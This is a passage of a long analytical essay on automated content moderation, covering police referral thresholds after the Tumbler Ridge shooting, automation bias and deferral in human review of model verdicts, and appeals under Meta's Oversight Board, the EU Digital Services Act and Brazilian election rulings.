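An unwanted police visit can do serious harm. In 2019 a neighbour in Fort Worth, Texas, asked the police to check on Atatiana Jefferson's house because the front door was open, and an officer shot her dead through a window. No software was involved, and one death can't show how often such visits go wrong. More commonly, a visit might frighten or humiliate the person, who might then not tell anyone next time. OpenAI gave a similar reason for limiting referrals over violence. It told the *Globe and Mail* that officers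 who turn up unannounced could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson about the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

A false alarm about suicide harms the person it is meant to protect, and platforms can take gentler steps before contacting the police. Meta shows support resources to people who search for terms related to suicide, and Instagram can alert parents who supervise a teenager's account. A platform can tolerate many more false positives when it responds by showing a helpline number than when it calls the police.

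### An innocent person investigated or a warning ignored

Many people's first reaction after Tumbler Ridge is that a company should always make the call. An unneeded visit costs an unpleasant hour, and a missed killer costs lives. The argument can be put as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *s* the chance that a report would stop it, *H* the harm it would cause and *F* the harm of an unneeded visit. Then reporting does more good than harm when:

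> p × s × H > (1 − p) × F

Suppose a killing is 10,000 times as bad as an unneeded visit, and the police would prevent one in ten of the planned killings reported to them. The company should then report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a real threat. At that threshold, the police would make about 1,000 unneeded visits for each real threat, or 10,000 for each killing they prevented.

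This is a good argument for a lower threshold than most people would guess. It would have favoured a call about Van Rootselaar if the reviewers put the danger at even 1%. But it treats *s* as fixed, and the experience with child abuse reports shows that it isn't. Police have limited time, so each false report makes them slower to reach the real ones. Take an invented unit that can investigate 100 reports a week and has no way to tell which are real:

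| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 300 | 900 |
| Real cases among them | 60 | 80 |
| Real cases investigated | 20 | 9 |

With the looser threshold, the company finds 20 more real cases, but fewer than half as many are investigated. Good sorting would reduce this effect, and NCMEC identified more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025. Still, past some point, a company protects fewer people by reporting more, even if we ignore the harm to innocent people who are reported.

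Harm to innocent people should count, and some groups would get more unneeded police visits than others. If a model reads a Black teenager's lyrics as a threat more often than a white teenager's, the Black teenager gets more of these visits, and perhaps more dangerous ones. The rule also needs a probability, and a model's score isn't one. A score of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance of violence only if somebody had followed up many users with that score and found that nine in ten became violent.

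Hiring more people to review flagged cases avoids some of this conflict. A company can then set a low threshold for sending a case to a reviewer and a much higher one for sending it to the police. This works only if reviewers are free to disagree with the flag, since they can come to trust it too much.

### Who should set the threshold

OpenAI set its own threshold for reports in June 2025 and later changed it. Companies know their systems best, but they have little incentive to weigh missed threats and false reports fairly. Families of people who die can sue a company that ignored a warning, while someone visited by police because of a false report may never learn which company made it. After a disaster, this will tend to make companies lower their thresholds, whether or not more reports would save anyone.

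British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that restricting who may use chatbots would not specify what a company has to do when it detects alarming behaviour.

I think legislators should decide how many people police should visit to prevent one death, because the decision affects everyone's freedom and engineers have no special authority over it.

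 Clinicians and police can advise on which signs matter, and companies can apply the rule.

A legal duty to report has its own risks. The US REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report enticement and trafficking as well as abuse images. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC thinks this gives a more realistic picture of the crimes, but Meta acknowledges that the surge in its own reports made them harder for police to sort. The law requires a report but doesn't specify what it must contain, so a company can comply by sending something useless. A Canadian law could avoid this by requiring specific contents, such as the surrounding conversation and a note of which parts of the accusation are a model's guess.

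Legislators would also need to know how many people each threshold affects. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that most of the company's enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, but doesn't give the number of users OpenAI banned for violence or referred to the police.

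## When human review corrects a model

Whether a human reviewer corrects a model's mistake depends on which verdicts the reviewer sees, what they know, and what they have the power to do. Companies often respond to worries about these mistakes by promising to keep people involved, but when Google's software flagged the father's medical photographs in San Francisco, human reviewers confirmed the mistake.

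### What "human oversight" can mean

Human review can mean at least four arrangements. Under *approval before action*, the model recommends an action, which takes effect only if a person agrees. In *review of selected cases*, which researchers call *deferral*, the model acts alone on most posts and the software sends the rest to people. In *sampling after the fact*, people re-examine some verdicts that have already taken effect. In *supervision of the whole system*, people choose the rules, the model and the threshold, watch the error rates and can switch the model off, but may never judge a post.

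A company can describe any of these as "human oversight", though they protect users very differently. On the football forum, approval before action would require a volunteer to read every post the model flags for removal, while supervision could mean the volunteer looks at a chart once a month.

Platforms vary just as widely in how much moderation they automate. X automatically handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate, according to its transparency report for 2024, cited in *HateBuffer* (2025). In Europe, TikTok's automated systems acted on more than 90% of violating content of all kinds before any person reviewed it. Neumann and colleagues write that human moderators now mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data.

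### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who has to judge 700 posts in an eight-hour shift has about 41 seconds for each. That may be enough time to recognize an advertisement for fake watches, but it's too short to look up a slur in another dialect.

Google's reviewers had the photographs but not the messages to the doctor, so more time wouldn't have helped them. Reviewers also need the authority to act on their own judgement, which OpenAI's review team lacked in the Tumbler Ridge case if British Columbia's allegation is true.

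Translation does not easily replace knowledge of the language. In *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, judged 16 Korean comments in English translation. Each got nine right. Both marked a comment about "rooting out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive. In Korea, "pro-Japanese collaborators" means people who served Japan's colonial government, and few Koreans would object to the comment.

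A reviewer with all of this can still go wrong by trusting the model too much.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in fields including aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

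In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports, and they corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra work. The task wasn't moderation, but many moderation tools also make correcting a verdict more work than accepting it. If a reviewer can accept a verdict with one click but has to choose a category and write a reason to reject it, the tool encourages agreement.

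In an experiment much closer to moderation, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*) showed 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law. Participants had to report the illegal posts and choose the legal provision that each one broke. A third worked alone, a third saw one provision that the AI suggested, with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions.

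The researchers set the AI to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other for every participant who had its help. When the AI was wrong, 46% of participants who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides, even though the arguments favoured the same wrong provision. Wrong suggestions misled participants most when they were close to the right answer.

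When the AI was right, the single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% compared with 82.0%, though that gap could be due to chance. It was also faster, with a median of about 3 minutes 24 seconds compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds.

These results allow a rough test of the claim that adding a person makes a system safer. Suppose people react to right and wrong suggestions at these same rates however often the model is right:

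| Model is right | Model alone | Person with one suggestion | Person with arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 74% | 80% |
| 80% of the time | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 83% | 81% |

If the model had been right 90% of the time, these participants would have made the results worse, because they rejected some correct suggestions and accepted some wrong ones. They were ordinary users dealing with criminal law, and trained moderators should do better. People might also learn to trust an accurate model more. But the table shows why a company can't assume a reviewer improves on the model, so it has to measure the two together.

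People can also ignore model predictions that would have helped them. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) had 232 people judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw how one group of annotators had rated each conversation, and the correct answer was the majority view of a much larger group. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with only those ratings, and 48.2% of the time when they also saw a well-trained model's prediction, even though that prediction was the most useful information they saw. A published review of many such experiments, cited in *ComplLLM*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

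Advice from a machine can still reduce human bias. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Without advice, people were biased in several ways towards the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as coming from an AI weakened most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced a new one. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves from real moderators' judgements to make sure they were good, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model gives wrong advice.

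### Whether an explanation helps or only persuades

A model's explanation is useful to a reviewer if it makes them more likely to accept right verdicts than wrong ones, and merely persuasive if it makes them equally likely to accept both.

Language models write persuasively whether or not they are right. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) collected ratings from 2,400 people, who found GPT-3's explanations fluent, informative and convincing. The researchers warned that a convincing explanation could lead a moderator to judge a harmless post hateful. GPT-3 is out of date, but newer models write better, which increases this danger when they are wrong.

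*Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) is unusual because it tested professional moderators. It found that structured explanations made them faster, which helps when they have a long queue. But moderators also get faster if they stop checking the model's judgments, so a platform would need to know how the explanations affect accuracy when the model is wrong.

An explanation's content seems to matter more than its presence. Guo and colleagues also trained a language model to point out evidence that the earlier annotators had tended to overlook. With these hints, people were right 60.9% of the time, about 11 percentage points more than without them. A reviewer can check a hint such as "the second line quotes someone else" against the post, but not a verdict such as "this is hateful, 94%". Even with the hints, people got nearly four in ten cases wrong.

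Showing people arguments on both sides also has limits. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, it helped participants choose the right law but didn't improve the reasons they wrote. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, about 92% of those who saw arguments on both sides still chose a severe penalty, compared with about 82% of those who saw one suggestion. That difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that seeing both sides made people more restrained.

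A platform can help keep a reviewer independent simply by hiding the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. This takes longer, so a platform might do it only for cases with serious penalties and a sample of the others.

### Deferral by confidence

Few platforms can afford careful review of every verdict, so they need a way to choose. The usual method is to send people the verdicts that the model is least sure about. Take an invented post, "Somebody should burn that place down", under a restaurant review:

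1. The model labels the post a threat.
2. The software estimates the probability that this label is right, say 0.58.
3. It compares the estimate with a threshold that the platform has set, say 0.70.
4. Because 0.58 is lower, the post goes to a reviewer. At 0.85, the software would have removed it.

It is hard to tell which of a model's verdicts are wrong. A platform can ask the model how confident it is, or look at the probability the model gave to its answer. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used both signals to train a second, simpler model to predict whether the first model's verdict was right. They also let the first model answer "inconclusive", either because evidence was missing or because the policy was unclear. Posts with missing evidence would go to a senior reviewer, and the platform would know to rewrite an unclear policy.

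The published scores allow a rough estimate of how well the method worked. GPT-4o mini made 150 mistakes in about 900 verdicts on English texts. The method sent 148 verdicts to reviewers, of which about 105 were wrong. It found 70% of the mistakes by sending a sixth of the verdicts, and the error rate among the rest was 6%, compared with 17% for all verdicts. A simpler method, based on the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers, sent 331 verdicts to find about 117 mistakes.

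The method worked much less well on harder material. On a set of short videos in 12 languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 45 mistakes, and it sent only about eight of them to reviewers. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made them more confident without making that confidence more reliable.

Most of the researchers work for Zefr, the advertising company behind the earlier comparison of models and reviewers, and their reported savings should be read with caution. They report that the method cut costs on the English texts by 71% compared with the best simpler method. But their formula includes both a cost for mistakes that get through and a credit for those that reviewers catch, which counts the same benefit twice. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed mistake. At that rate, the 148 reviews cost as much as 95 mistakes and prevented 105, a net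 saving of only about 10 mistakes. The saving would be much larger if reviews were cheaper or mistakes more serious.

Deferral depends on how reliably a model gives its wrong verdicts lower confidence than its right ones. Accurate confidence figures don't guarantee this. If a model is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every verdict, its figures are accurate but don't help reviewers find the mistakes. *Safety-Flag* found that models' stated confidence was on average higher than their accuracy. Developers can correct the figures afterwards, but this doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence. When people reviewed the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate in the other half fell, but by far more for some models than for others. Mazzoni and Failla likewise found that high confidence from one system, Jev, was a good sign that a verdict was right, while high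 confidence from another, Laya, was a poor guide even where its figures looked accurate.

### The mistakes that never reach a reviewer

Even a good ranking leaves most mistakes in place if the team is small. Suppose a model makes a million verdicts, 50,000 of them wrong, and reviewers can examine 20,000:

| Which verdicts people review | Wrong among them | Share of those that people fix | Mistakes left |
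|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20,000 | 1,000 | all | 49,000 |
| The least confident 20,000 | 10,000 | all | 40,000 |
| The least confident 20,000, with automation bias | 10,000 | 46% | 45,400 |
| A perfect selection | 20,000 | all | 30,000 |

In the second row, half of the verdicts the team reviews are wrong and the team corrects all of them, but 40,000 mistakes remain and the overall error rate falls only from 5% to 4%. The third row uses the 46% figure from people who saw a single wrong suggestion, and the result would be even worse if reviewers also reversed some correct verdicts. More staff would help, but reviewers would still never see mistakes that the model made with high confidence.

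Confident mistakes that escape human review may become more common as developers train more models on other models' labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers trained to detect hate speech in TikTok content, some on human labels and others on a language model's labels. With human labels, the classifiers made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with over 90% confidence, compared with 11% to 30% with labels from a GPT model and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen. Some of the classifiers trained on machine labels made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes would have escaped review.

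The problem appears in LLM-C3MOD, a complete system of people and models that Park's team built, which treats agreement between model runs as a sign of confidence. GPT-4o first searches the web and writes notes on the cultural background of a Korean comment. It then judges the comment three times using the notes. If all three verdicts agree, the decision is final. If they don't, three people who aren't Korean read the comment in English with the same notes, and the majority decides.

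The team tested this on 171 comments that take cultural knowledge to judge. The three runs agreed on 143 of them (84%), so people had to judge only the other 28. The runs and the reviewers together were right on 78% of the comments, compared with an average of 71% for GPT-4o alone.

Human review produced only part of that gain. On the 143 comments that nobody reviewed, accuracy was about six points above the baseline, probably because of the notes. Reviewers judged 21 of the other 28 correctly. Park and colleagues compare this with 43% (12 of 28) for GPT-4o, but that was the worst of its three runs, which averaged about 15 of 28.

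The runs were unanimous and wrong on 31 comments, and the reviewers got another seven wrong, so no person reviewed about four-fifths of the system's mistakes. Park's team points out that 17 of the 31 were hard enough that Korean annotators had disagreed about them. But the annotators had all agreed on the other 14, so a Korean reader would probably have caught those mistakes.

The notes helped reviewers who lacked the cultural background. In a separate test on 12 comments, their accuracy rose from 22% to 61% when they had notes. Their first score could fall that far below 50% because they were allowed to answer "I don't know". They judged the same comments twice, so practice may explain some of the rise. GPT-4o's accuracy on those comments rose from 67% to 92%, so the model alone did much better than the people it was supposed to help. It would be better to employ reviewers who know Korea.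 Korean annotators matched the accepted answer 89% of the time on the full dataset, though that set was easier and their own votes had decided the answers.

### Other ways to choose cases

A platform can also defer by *stakes*, and send people the verdicts that would do the most harm if wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which is about checking language models in general, proposes that priority should depend on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and what the review costs. One simple version is:

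> priority = chance of a mistake × chance that the reviewer fixes it × harm / minutes of review

Suppose a deleted comment has a 40% chance of being a mistake, would do one unit of harm if it is, and takes a minute to review. A deleted business account has a 5% chance of being a mistake, would do 100 units of harm, and takes five minutes. If the reviewer would fix either mistake, reviewing the comment prevents an expected 0.4 units of harm per minute and reviewing the account prevents 1. The account should therefore come first, even though the model is far more confident about deleting it. But if the reviewer can't read the account owner's language, the chance of a fix may be close to zero, and the review would be wasted.

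In that paper's own test, with enough staff to review 20% of answers, this fuller kind of ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of harm. It did better on another, but the result depended on assumptions about which mistakes people could fix.

The stakes also matter when a model misses hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated reviewers who prioritized tweets by a score combining how hateful each seemed with how much attention it was getting. With the staff the platform had reported, this prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate in six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost about $21 million for German. As a share of the company's yearly revenue, it would have cost about 1.3% for English and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. These estimates are probably too high because the researchers chose cautious assumptions,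 but they also assumed that reviewers would act soon after a tweet was posted.

Deferral by *type of content* uses what people already know about a model's weaknesses. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a system in which moderators decide in advance when to trust the model. A platform could let a model remove spam but send every flagged post with a reclaimed slur to a person, however confident the model is. This catches some of the confident mistakes that deferral by confidence misses. But the software has to recognise the type first, so a rule that sends coded hate to a person will miss any post that the model doesn't recognise as coded hate.

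Reviewing a *random sample* fixes the fewest mistakes for the effort, as the first row of the table shows, but it is the only method here that shows how many mistakes the others miss. In the example, 4% of the unreviewed verdicts are wrong. If people reviewed 2,000 of these at random, they would find about 80 mistakes and could estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. A language with 1% of the posts would contribute only about 20 verdicts, so the platform would need to draw a larger sample from languages with few posts.

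The methods work best together. A company able to do 20,000 reviews could reserve some for the sample and for all its account bans, then use the rest on risky types of content and doubtful verdicts. It could use the sample's results to decide whether to change that division.

### Corrections that reach beyond one post

A reviewer who restores a post usually helps one user, but can help thousands if the correction also changes how the model treats similar posts.

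Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, tested whether lessons from earlier labelled cases improved a moderation system for chatbots. For each new text, their software added the ten most relevant lessons to the prompt, and the model chose the exact category from a detailed list of harms. Its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 82.1% with these lessons, but only to 57.0% with lessons picked at random. Accuracy was slightly lower with 30 lessons than with ten.

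The gain was mostly in naming the right kind of harm. The share of harmless texts wrongly flagged rose from 6.4% to 7.1%. A short general summary of past lessons gave lower accuracy, 69.4%, but wrongly flagged only 5.2% of harmless texts, so a platform worried mainly about wrongful removals might prefer it.

A mistaken correction can also spread to other posts. If one reviewer labels "He be playing too much" as an insult and the software gives the model that case whenever a similar post appears, the model may repeat the mistake. Someone therefore has to check the stored cases, preferably someone who knows the dialect.

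Human review of a model requires staff who can notice a pattern and get it fixed. One Meta employee, quoted by Harrison Dupré, tried to report a problem to teams that the employee found the company had disbanded.

### Whether models should only assist people

Neumann and colleagues think that language models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation. Their main reason is responsibility, so a more accurate model wouldn't satisfy them:

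1. Users must be able to contest a moderation decision, and someone must answer for it.
2. A language model can't take responsibility for what it generates.
3. So a language model shouldn't make moderation decisions on its own.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion follows only if nobody else can answer for the model's verdict. When a self-checkout machine overcharges someone, the supermarket answers for it. An employee checks the receipt and refunds the money, without having watched every sale. Similarly, a company can answer for its model if users can reach a person with the power to reverse the verdict. The argument supports giving users that access more than it supports having a person approve every decision.

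Human approval can make it less clear who is responsible for a removal. If a reviewer has ten seconds to confirm each one, the company can say that a person decided, though that person had no real chance to disagree.

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) argues for human oversight because models fail on some test posts. This is a weak basis for requiring oversight permanently, because models improve and people fail on such posts too.

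There are too many posts for people to approve every decision to leave one up, which is a common objection to assist-only moderation, but approving every removal may be feasible. TikTok's automated systems made about 105 million removals in Europe in half a year. At 30 seconds each, about 840 full-time reviewers could have approved them all. The company could afford that, but it would be a poor use of the reviewers' time. By TikTok's own figures, at most one removal in 42 was a mistake, and people who almost always agree with a machine tend to stop looking closely. The same reviewers could instead spend several minutes on each of the cases most likely to be wrong.

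*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) favours such a division, in which models decide easy cases and give human experts reasons to consider in hard ones. But it is difficult to tell which cases are easy. For example, the software would have classed as easy the 14 Korean comments that every annotator read correctly but GPT-4o got wrong in every run.

The hate-speech study of Twitter recommends a stricter approach, in which models sort the posts and people make the decisions. Its evidence is strong for hate speech but much more limited for spam and scams.

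Assist-only moderation is right for some decisions but wasteful for others. People should approve account deletions and reports to the police before they take effect, because these are relatively rare and hard to undo. People should also decide the types of cases that models are known to misread, such as quoted hate and reclaimed slurs. A model can reasonably remove spam alone if a random sample shows that it seldom errs and users can get mistakes reversed quickly. The sample has to cover each language separately. If a platform can't find enough people who read a language to check its sample, it has no basis for treating any case in that language as routine.

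## Appeals, audits and legal duties

A platform will remove some permitted posts and ban some innocent users even if human reviewers approve its most serious decisions. The affected users need a way to appeal, and outsiders need a way to check how often the system is wrong.

### What a working appeal needs

Suppose a woman posts that a man on the bus shouted "go back to your own country" at her. A model removes her post as hate speech, and she appeals.

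She first needs to know what the platform thinks she did. "Your post broke our rules on hate speech" gives her very little to answer. If the notice quotes the offending words, she can see that the model mistook the man's words for hers. She then needs somewhere to explain this.

An appeal needs a different decision-maker. The same model, given the same text and instructions, will almost certainly return the same verdict. A model that also received the user's explanation might do better, but anyone, including a bigot, can write "I was only quoting", so someone has to judge whether the explanation is believable.

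The remedy also has to arrive in time. The woman's post can probably wait a day, but a candidate's livestream from a rally can't.

Some of the cases described earlier fall short of this. TikTok's app gave Miller no way to appeal the removal of her video about abortion pills, and Meta refused Camille Hanson a second review of her ban.

In March 2026, Meta said people would still play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. That could mean that a person reads every appeal, or that people read a few and supervise the software that handles the rest. Meta is also giving its AI assistants a larger role in helping users. An assistant could explain a rule or help someone write a clearer appeal, but users who can reach only an assistant have no real appeal unless it can reverse the ban or pass the case to someone who can.

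### The Oversight Board's account cases

Until 2026, Meta's Oversight Board could reverse the company's decisions on posts but not on whole accounts, as a member explains in the Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. The Board published its first ruling on a ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, on 4 June 2026.

Meta chose the case, and the ban was easy to defend. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and the Board agreed that the permanent ban was right.

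The Board was much more critical of how Meta reached its decision. Meta reviewed the threats only because the journalist knew people at the company. After her first complaint, staff removed a post that called her a "whore". They found the bullseye posts only after a second complaint. The Board pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. People a platform fails to protect therefore need a working appeal as much as people it wrongly bans.

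More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, mostly from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others couldn't appeal, or lost their appeals "within moments". Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes support from an agent, and still got no useful help.

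People who comment on such a case are not a random sample of banned users, and the Board calls many of these experiences anecdotal. The comments are also weak evidence about Meta's March promise, since most were probably submitted before it. The Board had taken the case on 20 January, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Still, if Meta rejects an appeal within seconds, it is hard to believe that a person examined it.

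The Oversight Board also found that Meta's published rules contradict each other. One page says a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes (recorded violations), and another says ten. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking the rules. The only restriction before a permanent ban is losing the ability to broadcast live, which many people never do. The banned man had received this penalty ten times. Without temporary suspensions, a model's mistake about a serious violation can get someone permanently banned, whereas a week's suspension would leave time to correct the mistake.

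Under the Board's principles for fairer appeals, users should be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire", and should learn what part automation played. The Board also wrote that an appeal is not effective if a company runs the decision through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs".

The Board asked companies to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially for violations that lead to an immediate ban, but did not ask for a person to hear every appeal. This leaves open who decides which cases are edge cases. If the model decides, the mistakes it makes with high confidence won't be counted among them.

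The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a test, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Meta welcomed the decision, emphasised that the Board had upheld the ban, and said it would give an update after reviewing the Board's suggestions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

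The Oversight Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, so a second case may produce firmer demands. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), announced on 2 December, concerns an Instagram account that had posted only its profile picture. The picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and the account's name contained a racial slur and a reference to Jewish people. Two users reported the account, and a human reviewer's decision led to the ban.

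The Board will examine when a name or picture alone justifies a ban. This is again the problem of telling use from mention, here for a whole account. A museum of Romanian history could use the same photograph, and if its account had no posts, a reviewer or a model would have only the name and description to judge by. In this case the slur makes an innocent explanation unlikely. The user never appealed, and the Board is hearing the case only because Meta referred it.

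### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has turned most of the requirements for a working appeal into law. Its Digital Services Act exempts small companies from many duties and applies the strictest ones only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account to give the user a clear and specific reason. The platform must identify the law or rule, describe the facts it relied on, explain how to contest the decision, and disclose any use of automation. TikTok disclosed its use of automation in its public record of the fully automated harassment removal in May 2026. The Act therefore allows software to remove a post with no human involvement, as long as the platform discloses this.

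In the EU, *Article 20* gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, if it wrongly removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't legally make them solely by automated means.

The human review requirement offers less protection than it appears to, because a reviewer who confirms the model's decision after ten seconds arguably meets it. The article also requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way but sets no deadline.

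*Article 21* lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must take part in good faith, but the decision isn't binding, and the user can still go to court. Meta told Hanson that she couldn't request another review, but that was true only of Meta's own process. If she was still in Portugal, she could have gone to one of these bodies.

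According to the European Commission, by early 2026 users had contested about 165 million decisions over two years through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms had reversed roughly 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

These figures are not error rates, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some outside bodies find for the user by default if the platform doesn't send them the disputed content. But platforms did correct tens of millions of decisions that would otherwise have stood. The outside bodies handle so few cases that they hardly affect the total.

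Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible error rate. The largest platforms must report twice a year and, under Article 42, break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

The breakdown is more than most countries require, but it has gaps. A platform can publish a figure close to precision, as TikTok did, without reporting how many violations it missed. It doesn't have to report separate figures for posts about Muslims or disabled people. The breakdown also covers only the EU's 24 official languages, which don't include Arabic or Turkish, though millions of people in the EU speak them.

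*Articles 34 and 35* require the largest platforms to assess each year whether their services, including their moderation systems, create serious risks to such things as free expression, equal treatment and elections. They must take regional and linguistic differences into account, then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, such as testing and changing their algorithms. They must also assess the risks before launching a function likely to have a critical effect on them. Giving half of a review team's work to a language model seems to count as launching such a function, though a company could argue that it has only changed an existing one.

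The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram broke the Act's rules on appeals because users couldn't add explanations or evidence. Meta disputed this. That December, the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

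### Brazil's election orders

A 90-day procedure is too slow to help a candidate with two weeks left to campaign. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) acted much faster when President Lula's campaign complained that Meta was restricting his posts.

On 10 October 2026, Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave Meta 48 hours to explain restrictions on posts from Lula's campaign (Richter, 2026, *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*). By 16 October, he had ordered Meta not to restrict the distribution of posts about the presidential candidates, and the full court unanimously upheld that order (Richter, 2026, *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos*).

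The TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) summarises the order's 17 parts. Meta had to permanently reverse the mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account and deliver the ads the campaign had paid for but not received. A person had to review restrictions on the candidates' advertising accounts. Meta's promise to do this within two hours was not simply voluntary, because an earlier court order had required the review, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026).

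The rule covered only the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. A newspaper went to the same court over at least 31 posts about the election that disappeared from Instagram between 72 hours before the first round of voting and 24 hours after it. The Jornal de Brasília's *Jornal vai ao TSE para impedir Meta de excluir conteúdo no Facebook* (2026) reported this on 22 October, 18 days after that round. Even if the newspaper won, readers could no longer use those posts to decide how to vote in the first round.

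In at least one case, a judge at the court ordered a human review of a video removed from Instagram, according to iG's *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material político* (2026). But a court can't order a review of every removed post. CTRL+Z's campaign *Meta, tira a mão da nossa eleição!* collected more than 1,000 reports of restrictions and bans. By its count, 22% involved accounts or posts restricted without explanation. The campaign opposed Meta and asked affected users to come forward, so its figures can't show how common such cases were.

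Richter (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* that the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.5 million) on 10 November, after Lula had won. The court charged 500,000 reais a day for three days and 1 million a day for six. Meta had complied late or only in part with several orders, including the one on human review. It had also supplied information in a foreign language, as aggregate figures or as general assurances.

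The court did not find that Meta had favoured a candidate. It said that such a finding would require strong proof of intent, which its fast procedure couldn't provide because it leaves no room for technical investigation. The judges could compare Meta's documents with their orders but couldn't examine the systems.

Meta already had a cross-check programme that lets it designate important accounts for human review before a decision takes effect. On 20 October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) asked why No Kings wasn't in the programme. They also said Meta should have referred the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to its expert reviewers.

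Cross-check is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, because a wrongful ban on a major campaign can affect millions of people. But it adds to the advantage that well-known and well-connected users already have. The threatened journalist knew people at Meta, and Athenia Rodney of JuneteenthNY had help from the *New York Times*. A user with few followers and no contacts has only the ordinary appeal.

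### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to run a complaints procedure, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Under the basic duty, users can complain about removals and bans that a platform imposed because it considered their content illegal. Only the largest services have wider duties, such as hearing complaints about removals under their own rules.

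The British law has no equivalent of the EU's outside dispute bodies and doesn't bar a platform from deciding complaints by software alone. But data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them. That right probably covers a permanent ban on a business account but not the removal of a single joke.

In the United States, federal law gives users no general right to an explanation or an appeal when a platform removes their posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually defeats lawsuits over removals, and the Supreme Court has treated a platform's choices about its feed as the platform's own speech. A 2021 Texas law requires large platforms to explain removals and decide appeals within 14 business days. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent a challenge to that law back to a lower court without deciding whether those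 duties are constitutional.

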